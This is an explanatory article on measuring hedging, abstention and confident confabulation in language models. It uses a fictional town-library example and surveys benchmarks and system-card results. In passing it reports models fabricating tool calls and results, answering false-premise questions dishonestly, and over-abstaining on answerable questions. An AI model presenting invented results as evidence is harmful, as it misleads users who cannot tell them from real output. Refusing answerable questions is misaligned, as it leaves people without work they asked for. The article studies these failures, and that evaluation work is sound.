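# Measuring expressed uncertainty and confident confabulation in language models when evidence is thin

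## Basic ideas about uncertainty, fabrication and evidence

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text one small piece at a time. When a model lacks adequate evidence to answer a question, it can report the gap, give a guess labeled as a guess, or present a fabrication as fact. Measuring how often each happens requires a few distinctions, which are easier to see in a hypothetical example.

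A user gives a model a short note about a town library. According to the note, the library opened in 1907 and a local brewer, Thomas Hale, paid for it. The user asks who designed the building. The answer isn't in the note, and the library is so obscure that the model learned nothing about it in training.

The model might answer, "The note does not say, and I don't know who the architect was." This is an abstention, in which the model declines to make the requested claim because it lacks knowledge or evidence. (A refusal on safety grounds can look similar but has a different cause.) The model might instead answer, "It was probably Edward Lyle." The word "probably" is a hedge, a sign of doubt attached to a claim the model still makes. Or it might answer, "Edward Lyle designed the building." This is a bare claim, a specific claim with no sign of doubt attached to it.

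Hedges and abstentions are both uncertainty markers, which are any wording that shows the reader that the model is unsure or does not know. A confabulation is a fluent, specific claim that the model makes without adequate support. Naming Lyle as the architect is a confabulation even if the model adds "probably", but a reader who sees "probably" may look the architect up before ordering a plaque.

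In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain that people strengthen claims with phrases such as "I am sure that" and weaken them with words such as "might". A claim can sound confident even without a strengthening phrase, because cooperative speakers flag their doubts and listeners therefore take an unflagged claim as something the speaker knows. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) likewise count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They consider confident errors more dangerous than hedged ones because the reader gets no cue to check them.

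Ulmer and colleagues open with a case from March 2025, when the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined a question. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, nearly 60% of all its answers were wrong and unhedged. Those chatbots are long out of date, but the example still shows that an error rate doesn't measure expressed uncertainty, since ChatGPT's would have been 67% even if it had hedged every mistake.

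### Where an answer comes from

A model can draw on material supplied with the question and on what it learned in training. The supplied material includes documents, search results or tool outputs, provided by the user or the surrounding software. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers call it parametric knowledge.

When its sources disagree, a model does not always follow the supplied text. In a keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) points to studies in which models often ignored the text they were given, since it can conflict with what they learned in training.

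A reader cannot tell from the finished text which source the model used. The model took "The library opened in 1907" from the note and made up "Edward Lyle designed the building," but the two sentences have the same grammar and tone. If the library were famous, the model might have accurately recalled the sentence about Lyle from training, and it would look the same. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes the hardest version of this problem, in which the supplied document overlaps with the model's training data. Reading and remembering can then produce identical text, so no check on the output alone can separate them.

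Asking a model where its answer came from may not reveal the true source. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies this question separately from whether the document supports the answer. One hypothesis in the paper is that the model doesn't consult a record of how it produced the answer and only judges whether the answer fits what it knows. Such a model could attribute a name to its memory just because the name sounds right. Software for tracing answers to their sources also has trouble. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that all the methods it tested performed near chance at labeling whether an answer came from the document or the model's memory.

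Part of this difficulty disappears when evidence is thin, meaning that the supplied material and the model's own knowledge together do not adequately support an answer. If neither source contains the architect's name, researchers do not have to work out which one "Lyle" came from. They must show that both lack the name, however, and the model's weights are much harder to inspect than a three-line note. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses extensive tests of what a model knows to build paired examples in which only one source is available at a time.

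### Confabulation, hallucination, error and lie

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and reached computing through clinical neurology. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients who made false statements they believed were correct, and he called these "pseudo-reminiscences". Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011), in *Confabulations (I)*, credit the later name "confabulation" to Bonhoeffer, Wernicke, Pick and Kraepelin. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished a dream-like, spontaneous kind from what he called confabulation of embarrassment, which, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, appears to make up for a gap in memory.

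Clinicians now usually distinguish spontaneous confabulations from provoked ones, which a question or memory test sets off. Provoked confabulation is closer to what language models do, and one patient's case closely resembles the library example. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man with severe memory loss after years of heavy drinking. Clinicians asked him a set of questions that included "Don't Know" items, to which the appropriate answer is "I don't know." When asked about Marilyn Monroe's father, he said the man had been a chauffeur.

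Healthy people can make up plausible answers on request. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) built test data by having people answer questions they didn't know the answers to. One question was about GROUP BY, a database command that gathers rows into groups. The reply wrongly described splitting a query into parts that run in parallel, but it was structured like a correct explanation.

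Confabulation differs from lying because the speaker doesn't know that the answer is untrue. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. Asked how he could already have four children, he replied that they were adopted, which was also untrue. Henry was sincere in both answers. Bortolotti also quotes a definition by Coltheart and Turner that would fit the library question almost word for word: a person who does not know the answer gives one anyway, instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive.

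That definition does not require the answer to be false. Other definitions do, but Bortolotti prefers those based on missing grounds, since someone without the relevant evidence may still be right by accident. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also argues against the standard definition of confabulation as false memory. If Edward Lyle did design the library, the bare claim would be true but just as badly grounded. Whether such a lucky guess should count as confabulation depends on the labelling criterion, which varies by task.

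Most people who write about language models say "hallucination" rather than "confabulation". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) objected to this in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* because a hallucination, in psychiatry, is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation" because the models are making things up, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) agree in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, but add that patients and models are alike only in their observable behaviour, filling gaps with something coherent, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. This matters little for measurement, because although a patient who confabulates believes the story, we can count how often a model names an architect without grounds even if we don't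 know whether it believes anything.

The term "hallucination" has survived these objections, and its meaning has broadened. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, trace its use in machine learning to the filling in of ungrounded details, which some early systems were designed to do. The term later came to cover a wide range of failures. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. The survey is small, but the gap between opinion and practice is unlikely to be due to chance. A published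 "hallucination rate" may therefore count a hedged answer, such as "probably Edward Lyle", together with the same answer stated flatly.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, and so do Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, who call a properly hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". This narrower sense still differs from confabulation. Suppose an old newspaper credited the library to the wrong architect and the model learned the mistake in training. If the model confidently repeated it, de Boer and colleagues would call the model misinformed, because it would be repeating something it had learned rather than filling a gap. Farquhar and colleagues also distinguish confabulation from errors learned from bad data, failures of reasoning, and "lies" in pursuit of a reward.

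A lie about the architect would require the model to have the right name and write a different one. On a thin-evidence question, the model has no right name to conceal. But Bortolotti also counts reporting something one knows to be ill-grounded as a form of lying or deceit. A model that had clear internal signs of doubt and still wrote the claim without qualification would come closer to that description. The text of one answer cannot show whether the model had such signs, which is one reason to compare a model's wording with its own uncertainty.

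### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the model does express doubt, perhaps as a percentage. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, at every level of confidence $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

When a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly.

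Yona and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy matches the only confidence level it uses. But the percentages can't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Out of 100 answers, a cut-off below 60% keeps them all, including the 40 wrong ones, and a cut-off above 60% discards them all, including the 60 right ones. The usual score for discrimination, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every pair ties here, so the model scores 0.5, which is chance, while perfect separation would score 1.

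Another model might also get 60 of 100 answers right but state 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are correct. It is just as well calibrated. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs and ties in another 750, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. Dropping the 30% group would cut the error rate from 40% to 10% but would also remove 15 correct answers. Conversely, a model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

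An AUROC of 0.81 is fairly typical. In the literature that Yona and colleagues review, values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by abstaining means losing 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. The scores they highlight come from models of the GPT-4 generation and older, so newer models may do better, but good calibration alone would not prevent this loss.

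Verbal hedges can have the same problem. A model that wrote "probably" before the library's opening year, Hale's gift and Lyle's name would be doing the equivalent of saying "60% sure" every time. Its hedge on the architect would be appropriate but wouldn't help the reader, because the other claims would carry the same hedge. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would still give the model full marks.

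### The chain of measurement

Getting from a pile of answers to a defensible number takes six steps, and a mistake early on carries through to the end.

1. Researchers create thin evidence. They leave the architect out of the note and check that the model cannot supply the name from memory. If it can, a correct recollection will pass for an invention.
2. They detect uncertainty markers and work out which claim each one applies to. "The library probably opened in 1907, and Edward Lyle designed it" contains a hedge, but the claim about Lyle is bare.
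3. They label confabulations, using a criterion that suits the task.
4. They compare the wording with the model's internal uncertainty, for instance by asking the question many times and seeing whether Lyle's name keeps coming back.
5. They compute rates. The marked-uncertainty rate is the share of thin-evidence questions on which the answer carries a marker about the missing point. The confident confabulation rate is the share on which the model states a confabulation as a bare claim. The over-marking rate comes from questions with good support, such as the library's opening year, and is the share on which the model hedges or abstains needlessly.
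6. They check the labels. Two careful people may disagree about whether "records suggest Edward Lyle" contains a hedge. Researchers often give the labelling to a second language model, a judge model, and then they have to find out how often it is wrong.

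## How to create conditions in which evidence is thin

Leaving the architect out of the note doesn't change what is in the model's memory. Researchers have made evidence thin in several ways, which differ mainly in how they handle memory and what else they change besides the evidence. The same model can look careful under one method and reckless under another, so a reported rate means little without a description of the test behind it.

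### Questions without documents

The simplest method is to ask for an obscure fact without giving the model any source material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that it publishes with new models. For its April 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked hard factual questions without web search and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. One set of questions, 100Q-Hard, was written by people for Anthropic's own use. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, the model answered 60.1% of these correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. On the questions it didn't answer correctly, it expressed uncertainty about a third of the time.

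The same model gave a different result on ECLeKTic. For this dataset, Google took questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages and translated each question into the other eleven. The model expressed uncertainty on 55.2% of the questions and answered 12.1% wrongly, so it expressed uncertainty on about 82% of those it didn't get right, compared with roughly 32% on 100Q-Hard. The choice of obscure questions made this difference, perhaps because 100Q-Hard contains more facts that the model has only partly learned.

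A fact's obscurity is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know it. A model may have learned a fact from a Hebrew article and fail to recall it when asked in Korean, even though the fact is still in its weights. And if researchers treat a wrong answer as proof that the model lacked the knowledge, they are using the same answer to establish the condition and to measure the behaviour they want to study under it.

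Asking about things that don't exist avoids most of this. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested models for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question. They wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, then removed the supporting documents and left only those that shared keywords with the question but didn't answer it. Six more questions came with contradictory or truncated documents, making 60 that a model should decline to answer.

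Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled 58 of the 60 unanswerable questions correctly in English, compared with 56 for OpenAI's GPT-5. But it also abstained on 20 of the 54 answerable questions, compared with five for GPT-5, so some of its success on the unanswerable ones came from a general tendency to abstain. Itai and colleagues could see this only because they had kept the answerable versions. Their prompt also told models to say so when the evidence was missing, so the scores partly measure how well models follow that instruction.

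Inventing names prevents a model from recalling particular facts about them, but the model can still draw on general knowledge. Itai and colleagues found that when a document broke off and general knowledge suggested how it might continue, models often made up the rest. A fictional library poses a similar problem, since a model knows roughly what small-town libraries from 1907 look like.

False-premise questions assume something untrue. Anthropic asked models about made-up concepts, theories and research in two forms, "Does X exist?" and "How is X typically applied?" It counted a model as dishonest if the model rejected X when asked directly but answered as if X were real when the user assumed it was. The direct question checks whether the model knew enough to correct the user, which isolates the effect of the user's assumption. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview was honest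 on 80.0% of these questions and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on 56.7%.

For the library, such a question might be "Which prize did Edward Lyle win for the building?" A model that replied "I don't know which prize he won" would abstain on the prize but accept an architect for whom there is no evidence.

### Removing evidence from the supplied material

Many tests start with an answerable question and remove the evidence for the answer. Suppose a fuller version of the note says that the architect was Walter Finch, and the town's records confirm this. Deleting that sentence from the note leaves the same question with thin evidence.

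*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) removes evidence from road scenes shown to models that can read images. In many pairs, the object in question stays visible but the information that would justify an answer, such as the object's earlier movement, is gone. Depending on the model, 30% to 71% of cases were still answered after the removal. Seeing a van seems to lead models to claim where it is going, much as reading a note full of facts about a library might lead them to make a claim about its architect.

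Deleting part of the evidence may still leave enough to answer the question. For example, if the note later mentions "Finch's original drawings" for the building, deleting the sentence that introduces him achieves very little. *EviBench* (2026), a test built on product information, separates cases where a source is missing but the remaining ones still answer the question from cases where they are insufficient. Abstaining is correct only in the insufficient cases.

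Deleting evidence also shortens the material. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that a program could therefore label the shorter set insufficient without reading it. To reduce this problem, the paper takes its deletion pairs from NeoQA, a dataset where each question has many evidence sets of one to 120 passages. Length is only weakly correlated with sufficiency in NeoQA, and counting passages scores 0.563 at telling sufficient sets from insufficient ones.

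Another option is to keep the material and change the question, as in the library example, where the note answers "Who paid for the building?" but not "Who designed it?" This keeps the length the same but can introduce a different giveaway. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* reports that counting how many of the question's words occur in the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. The count scored only 0.573 against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage. A question about the library's architect is therefore a much better test of whether a model detects the missing information in the note than a question about Mongolian rivers.

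Related material can also support part of an answer. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) builds four levels of context for questions that require several facts in combination. For the library they might look like this:

- **Unsupported:** the note describes the library but has nothing about its design.
- **Partly supported:** the note adds that the library's architect also designed the railway station.
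- **Just sufficient:** the note adds that Walter Finch designed the station.
- **Sufficient with extras:** the note adds the station's opening date and the cost of its roof.

The partly supported level is interesting because the note now discusses the architect but still doesn't identify him. The method rejects a set of contexts if an early level reveals the answer, if the just-sufficient level doesn't support it, or if the extra material changes the answer. Without these checks, a test could penalise a model for giving an answer that the context supports.

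Fixed test sets wear out as well. *RefusalBench* warns that models exploit quirks of particular datasets and memorise test items, and it generates new items by damaging good contexts instead. It has 176 ways of doing this, covering six kinds of uncertainty at three intensities. Even leading models at the time correctly declined fewer than half of the questions they should have declined when the task involved several documents. ("Refusal" here means abstention over flawed evidence.)

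### Missing attachments and tools

A user may write "According to the attached note, who designed the library?" and forget to attach the note. A model can't have learned the contents of a stranger's unsent note in training, so researchers have less need to check what it has memorized, though they would need to if the attachment were a well-known text such as the Gettysburg Address. The model can detect that the note is missing by checking the conversation.

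Anthropic calls inventions of this kind input hallucinations. It tested Mythos Preview for them with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asked the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the necessary tool was not connected. In the other, the prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as an attachment, the text for an unfilled placeholder or an earlier conversation that never happened. The right response was to point out the missing tool or ask for the missing material.

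According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts, which leaves about 76 and 31 failures out of 500 each. Earlier Claude models often wrote out a fake tool call followed by a fake result. This is worse for a reader than a made-up architect, because the fake result looks like evidence.

The summary also contrasts Mythos Preview's 84.8% with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and calls the improvement dramatic. That comparison is unfair to the older model because, as the card notes, Anthropic chose the prompts by looking for places where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. Any model will look bad on prompts chosen for its own failures. The choice also makes the other models' figures a poor guide to ordinary use, where most prompts are not selected to elicit hallucinations.

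Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on missing tools and 91.8% on missing context. Its two-point deficit on missing context is too small to mean much with only 500 prompts. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again includes a test of missing context. By September, Anthropic had dropped the separate section. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on a broad automated audit, in which the new model was less likely to hallucinate inputs than its predecessors.

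### Labelling context as sufficient

Researchers often already have a set of questions and retrieved documents and must work out which pairs contain enough evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. Researchers can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and $A'$ doesn't have to be correct. If the note wrongly named Samuel Orme as the architect, it would still be sufficient.

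The definition of sufficient context is strict about missing information. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the context contains only "Ali lives in Paris", Joren and colleagues call the context insufficient, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Most people would answer "France" from the first sentence alone, and a model that did the same would be counted as answering without enough evidence.

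Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs by hand and used them to test automatic labellers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. A simpler method, searching the context for the known correct answer, matched them on 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label questions from three datasets and sorted several models' answers by whether the context was sufficient.

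The models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. These were models of the GPT-4o generation, so the figures are dated, but the reasons for them still apply. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could be right. For others, the context supplied part of the information and the model knew the rest. One question asked which role the star of a film had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model had to recall. Sometimes the model picked the intended reading of an ambiguous question, and sometimes the automatic labeller was wrong.

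Joren and colleagues think that ordinary recall explains most of the correct answers, since the models also got many of these questions right without documents. Recall can't explain all of them, because some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents. A document can apparently help a model produce a fact that it couldn't produce alone.

Leaving an answer out of the context does not prove that the model doesn't know it. Suppose a model is given 100 questions with insufficient context and answers 40 correctly from memory. It confidently makes up answers to 15 of the other 60. The confident confabulation rate is 15% over all 100 questions, but evidence was thin on at most 60 of them, and over those 60 the rate is 25%. A model that remembered more answers would have a lower rate over all 100 questions, even if it were no more likely to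 express uncertainty when it lacked an answer.

Adding documents can also make a model abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of the drop is appropriate, because the documents often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of context makes models more confident. If they are right, asking a question with no documents and asking it with documents that lack the answer are different tests.

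### Measuring sufficiency by success

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) measures what a particular model can do with the text rather than judging the text itself. The method, published in October, has three stages.

They first build many versions of each problem. An evidence state $x$ is a question together with some subset of the available evidence. One of their datasets, MuSiQue, has questions whose answers depend on three Wikipedia paragraphs. Its states include the question alone, the question with three unhelpful paragraphs, and the question with various combinations of one, two or all three useful paragraphs. Every state except the question alone has three paragraphs, with related but unhelpful ones filling any empty places, and the order is shuffled. Among these states, the number and position of the paragraphs therefore don't reveal how much useful evidence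 is present. The other two datasets consist of medical cases, where the states add different sections, such as imaging or laboratory tests, to the patient's history. These cases aren't padded, so those with more evidence are also longer.

Next, a frozen copy of the model answers from each state $K = 10$ times. A grader gives each answer a score $r^{(k)}$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the average estimates the model's true probability of success, $p^*(x)$:

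$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}.$$

Li and colleagues measure sufficiency with $p^*(x)$, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the model. On the same MuSiQue test states, average success was 0.25 for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, 0.31 for one with 27 billion, and 0.43 for the larger Kimi K2.6, so the same text was sufficient more often for Kimi.

In the last stage they train the model to predict its success before it answers. The prompt asks whether the available information is enough, and the model must choose between A, to answer, and S, to seek more information. Its probability of choosing A over S is its confidence, $c(x)$. Training moves this number towards the measured success rate, a procedure that Li and colleagues call SuffiCE. Good confidence has to meet two conditions. It should be calibrated across states,

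$$\mathbb{E}[p^*(x) \mid c(x) = c] = c,$$

and it should be sensitive to evidence, so that for any two states $s$ and $t$ of the same problem,

$$c(x_t) - c(x_s) \approx p^*(x_t) - p^*(x_s).$$

The second condition is needed because a constant confidence can be calibrated. Suppose a model always names the architect correctly when the note includes him and never does when the note omits him. A constant confidence of 0.5 meets the first condition, but it stays the same when the success rate goes from 0 to 1.

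Li and colleagues score confidence in three ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and success rate, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. AUROC again measures discrimination. The change correlation is the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success as a problem gains evidence. Training changed the three scores for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as follows.

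| Dataset | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (diagnosis, four options) | 0.127 to 0.080 | 0.788 to 0.857 | 0.353 to 0.447 |
| MedQA (diagnosis, free text) | 0.143 to 0.091 | 0.744 to 0.826 | 0.413 to 0.489 |
| MuSiQue (three-paragraph questions) | 0.182 to 0.092 | 0.738 to 0.830 | 0.274 to 0.717 |

Across all four models tested, the Brier score fell by 20% to 60% and AUROC rose by up to 0.16. The gains in sensitivity were large on MuSiQue but modest on the medical cases. For Kimi K2.6 on MedQA, the change correlation after training was 0.467, with a standard deviation of 0.064 over three runs, compared with 0.438 for a simple rescaling of the original confidence, a difference that could easily be noise.

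In some MuSiQue questions, each paragraph leads to the next, and only the third gives the answer. With only the first two, the untrained model's confidence averaged 0.71, but its success rate was 0.06. After training, confidence was 0.16. The untrained model treated each additional paragraph as progress, although the questions were almost never answerable without the last one. A partly supported question is therefore a harder test of a model's caution than one with no support, and a test set that contains only complete and empty notes would miss this overconfidence.

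Success rates also have weaknesses as a measure of evidence. They count lucky guesses. On MIMIC, where the model picks one of four diseases, random choice would succeed a quarter of the time. A low rate may mean that the text lacks the answer or that the model can't piece it together. Itai and colleagues saw this when nearly all models failed to extract data from large tables that they had split up and shuffled. Ten samples can also miss what a model is able to recall. A model that can recall a name one time in twenty will miss it in all ten attempts about 60% of the time. A low success rate is much stronger evidence of a gap if the rate becomes high once the missing piece is added.

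### Matched versions of the library question

In the library example, the model gets the same question with several versions of the note. Every version includes the opening year and Thomas Hale's gift, and only one sentence changes between versions.

| Version | Sentence in the note | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name present | "Walter Finch designed the building." | Walter Finch |
| Name absent | "The building has a slate roof." | The note doesn't say |
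| Name hinted at | "The architect also designed the railway station." | The note doesn't name the architect |
| False name | "Samuel Orme designed the building." | Samuel Orme, according to the note |

The detail about the slate roof keeps the absent version from being shorter than the others. If a model fails when the name is present, it may be abstaining too readily or misreading the note, so we can learn little from its abstention on the absent version. The hinted version tests whether mentioning the architect is enough to make the model produce a name.

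The false version needs separate treatment. A model that answers "Samuel Orme" gives a wrong answer that the note supports, so it hasn't confabulated in the sense used here. The context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Counting these answers as confabulations would confuse inventing an answer with relying on a bad source. The false version can still test memory, because a model that answers "Walter Finch" almost certainly got the name from somewhere other than the note.

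A control without any document tests memory more directly. The question has to name the town, because "Who designed the building?" with no note attached only tests how the model handles a missing attachment. Researchers would ask it perhaps ten or twenty times in fresh conversations and check whether any answer names Finch. If even one does, the model may be recalling his name when it answers "Walter Finch" to the absent version, and the item should not count as thin evidence for that model without further checks.

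A model that doesn't give the correct name in the control may still recall it when shown a document, since Joren and colleagues found that a document can help a model reach an answer it couldn't give alone. Hale's name or the year 1907 might help the model in the same way, so it is worth sampling the absent and hinted versions repeatedly too and checking those answers for the correct name. An item that passes for one model may fail for its successor, whose training data might include a newly digitised town history, so researchers have to rerun the controls with every new model.

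## How to detect uncertainty in a written answer

After asking a model the library question many times, a researcher needs to identify which answers contain warnings of uncertainty. This requires finding the words that express doubt and then working out which claim they apply to. Most detectors are better at finding the words than at matching them to a claim.

### Counting phrases

The simplest detector searches each answer for a fixed list of words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives its full list, written for models' explanations of moral verdicts. It contains "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus any word that begins with "seem" or "appear". The program matches whole words, so "maybe" isn't also counted as "may". It ignores a match if one of the three words before it is "not",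 "no", "never" or a similar word.

The list is short on purpose, to keep out words that often mean something else. It still does badly on these answers about the library.

| Answer | Hedges found | What the reader learns about the architect |
|---|---|---|
| "Visitors may photograph the building, which Edward Lyle designed." | 1 | It was Lyle |
| "Edward Lyle's name appears on the cornerstone as architect." | 1 | It was Lyle |
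| "Edward Lyle designed it, and it is perhaps his finest work." | 1 | It was Lyle |
| "I could be wrong about some details. The library opened in 1907, and Edward Lyle designed it." | 1 | It was Lyle, though some unnamed detail may be wrong |
| "The note does not say; perhaps Edward Lyle designed it." | 0 | Lyle is a guess |
| "I don't know who designed it." | 0 | The model doesn't know |

In the photography answer, "may" gives permission. In the cornerstone answer, "appears" means "is visible", and the invented cornerstone makes the invented architect look better supported. The "perhaps" about Lyle's finest work hedges a judgment of his career, not the claim that he designed the library. When the model offers Lyle as a guess, the "not" in "does not say" is within three words of "perhaps", so the negation rule deletes the only hedge. These sentences were written to make the hedge-word list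 fail, so they can't show how often it usually fails, but they are all ordinary English.

Longer lists fix some mistakes and cause others. Adding "I don't know" would flag the abstention in the table, but also "I don't know, but it was Edward Lyle", which still names an architect. Adding "I think" would flag "I think it was Edward Lyle", but also "I think you'll find it was Edward Lyle", a polite correction that expresses no doubt.

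*When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes a related failure in labelling an interview with the investor Ray Dalio. A keyword list labelled one of his sentences emphatic because it contained "everyone". The 202-word sentence opens with "I think" and repeats the phrase several times, and a language model labelled it hedged. Adding "I think" to the list would help, but the program still couldn't detect that the phrase applies to the whole sentence rather than just the words beside it.

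Some hedging words have too many other uses to include in a list of hedges. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used Google's Gemini to extract the phrases that radiologists use to express doubt about a finding. The most common was "or", with 373 extractions, followed by "likely" with 239. "Or" also expresses doubt in "Edward Lyle or Samuel Orme designed the building", but a list that included it would flag nearly every long answer. The radiology prompt avoids this problem by naming one finding and asking only for words that express uncertainty about it. For the library, an equivalent prompt would ask which words, if any, express doubt about who the architect was.

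When a language model extracts hedges, the results still depend on its instructions. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) correctly picks out both "I think" and "I could be mistaken" from one sentence, but it excludes phrases that mention historical records. The model might therefore find no hedge in "Historical records suggest Edward Lyle", though many people would count "suggest" as one.

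### When markers follow the style of the training text

Even an accurate count of uncertainty markers may reflect style rather than uncertainty. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese. They asked it familiar and unfamiliar questions, sampled 30 to 50 answers to each, and counted markers such as the phrases for "do not know" and "have not heard". The marker rate was 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, whereas it should be higher on unfamiliar questions if the markers express uncertainty.

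The proposed explanation is that officials in the old histories often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer, and the model learned the phrase as part of that kind of exchange. It had no similar pattern to follow for modern topics like the internet, so it made something up.

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on seven other models. Four English GPT-2 models, trained on web text, had marker rates between 2.7% and 5.7%, with no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Three Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and other web text, never exceeded 0.7%, perhaps because encyclopedias contain little hedging.

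The evidence for the reversal is thin. Chen and colleagues call it suggestive because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and they describe their keyword counting as crude. They also conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. That is too strong, because their models also differ in language, size and test questions. All eight are small, with at most 1.56 billion parameters, and none had assistant training, in which developers teach a model to answer users helpfully and can teach it to admit ignorance. We can therefore infer little about current chatbots from these rates, but they are another reason to compare the marker rate on thin-evidence questions with the rate on well-supported ones.

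### Scoring how decisive a claim sounds

A yes-or-no detector treats "almost certainly Edward Lyle" and "conceivably Edward Lyle" as the same. Decisiveness scoring rates each claim from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader would think it is to be true, based only on its wording. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps and then checks the scores against people's judgments.

A judge model first splits the answer into claims. "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" becomes two claims, and only the one about his birth year is hedged. The prompt includes worked examples for awkward cases. "I don't know which episode you're referring to" contains no claim, but an answer that opens with "I'm not really sure" and then names an episode does. By the same rule, "I don't know, but it was Edward Lyle" contains a claim about Lyle. This works less well when an answer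 offers alternatives, because two episodes joined by "or" become separate claims even though the model asserted neither on its own.

The judge then rates the wording. It has to look at the original sentence for this, because the extracted claim has lost its hedge. The prompt includes rated examples, several of which match the results of a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider on how people read probability phrases. Some of the survey's average readings are:

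| Phrase | Average reading |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 |
| highly likely | 0.87 |
| likely | 0.71 |
| probably | 0.69 |
| better than even | 0.58 |
| about even | 0.51 |
| unlikely | 0.21 |
| almost no chance | 0.07 |

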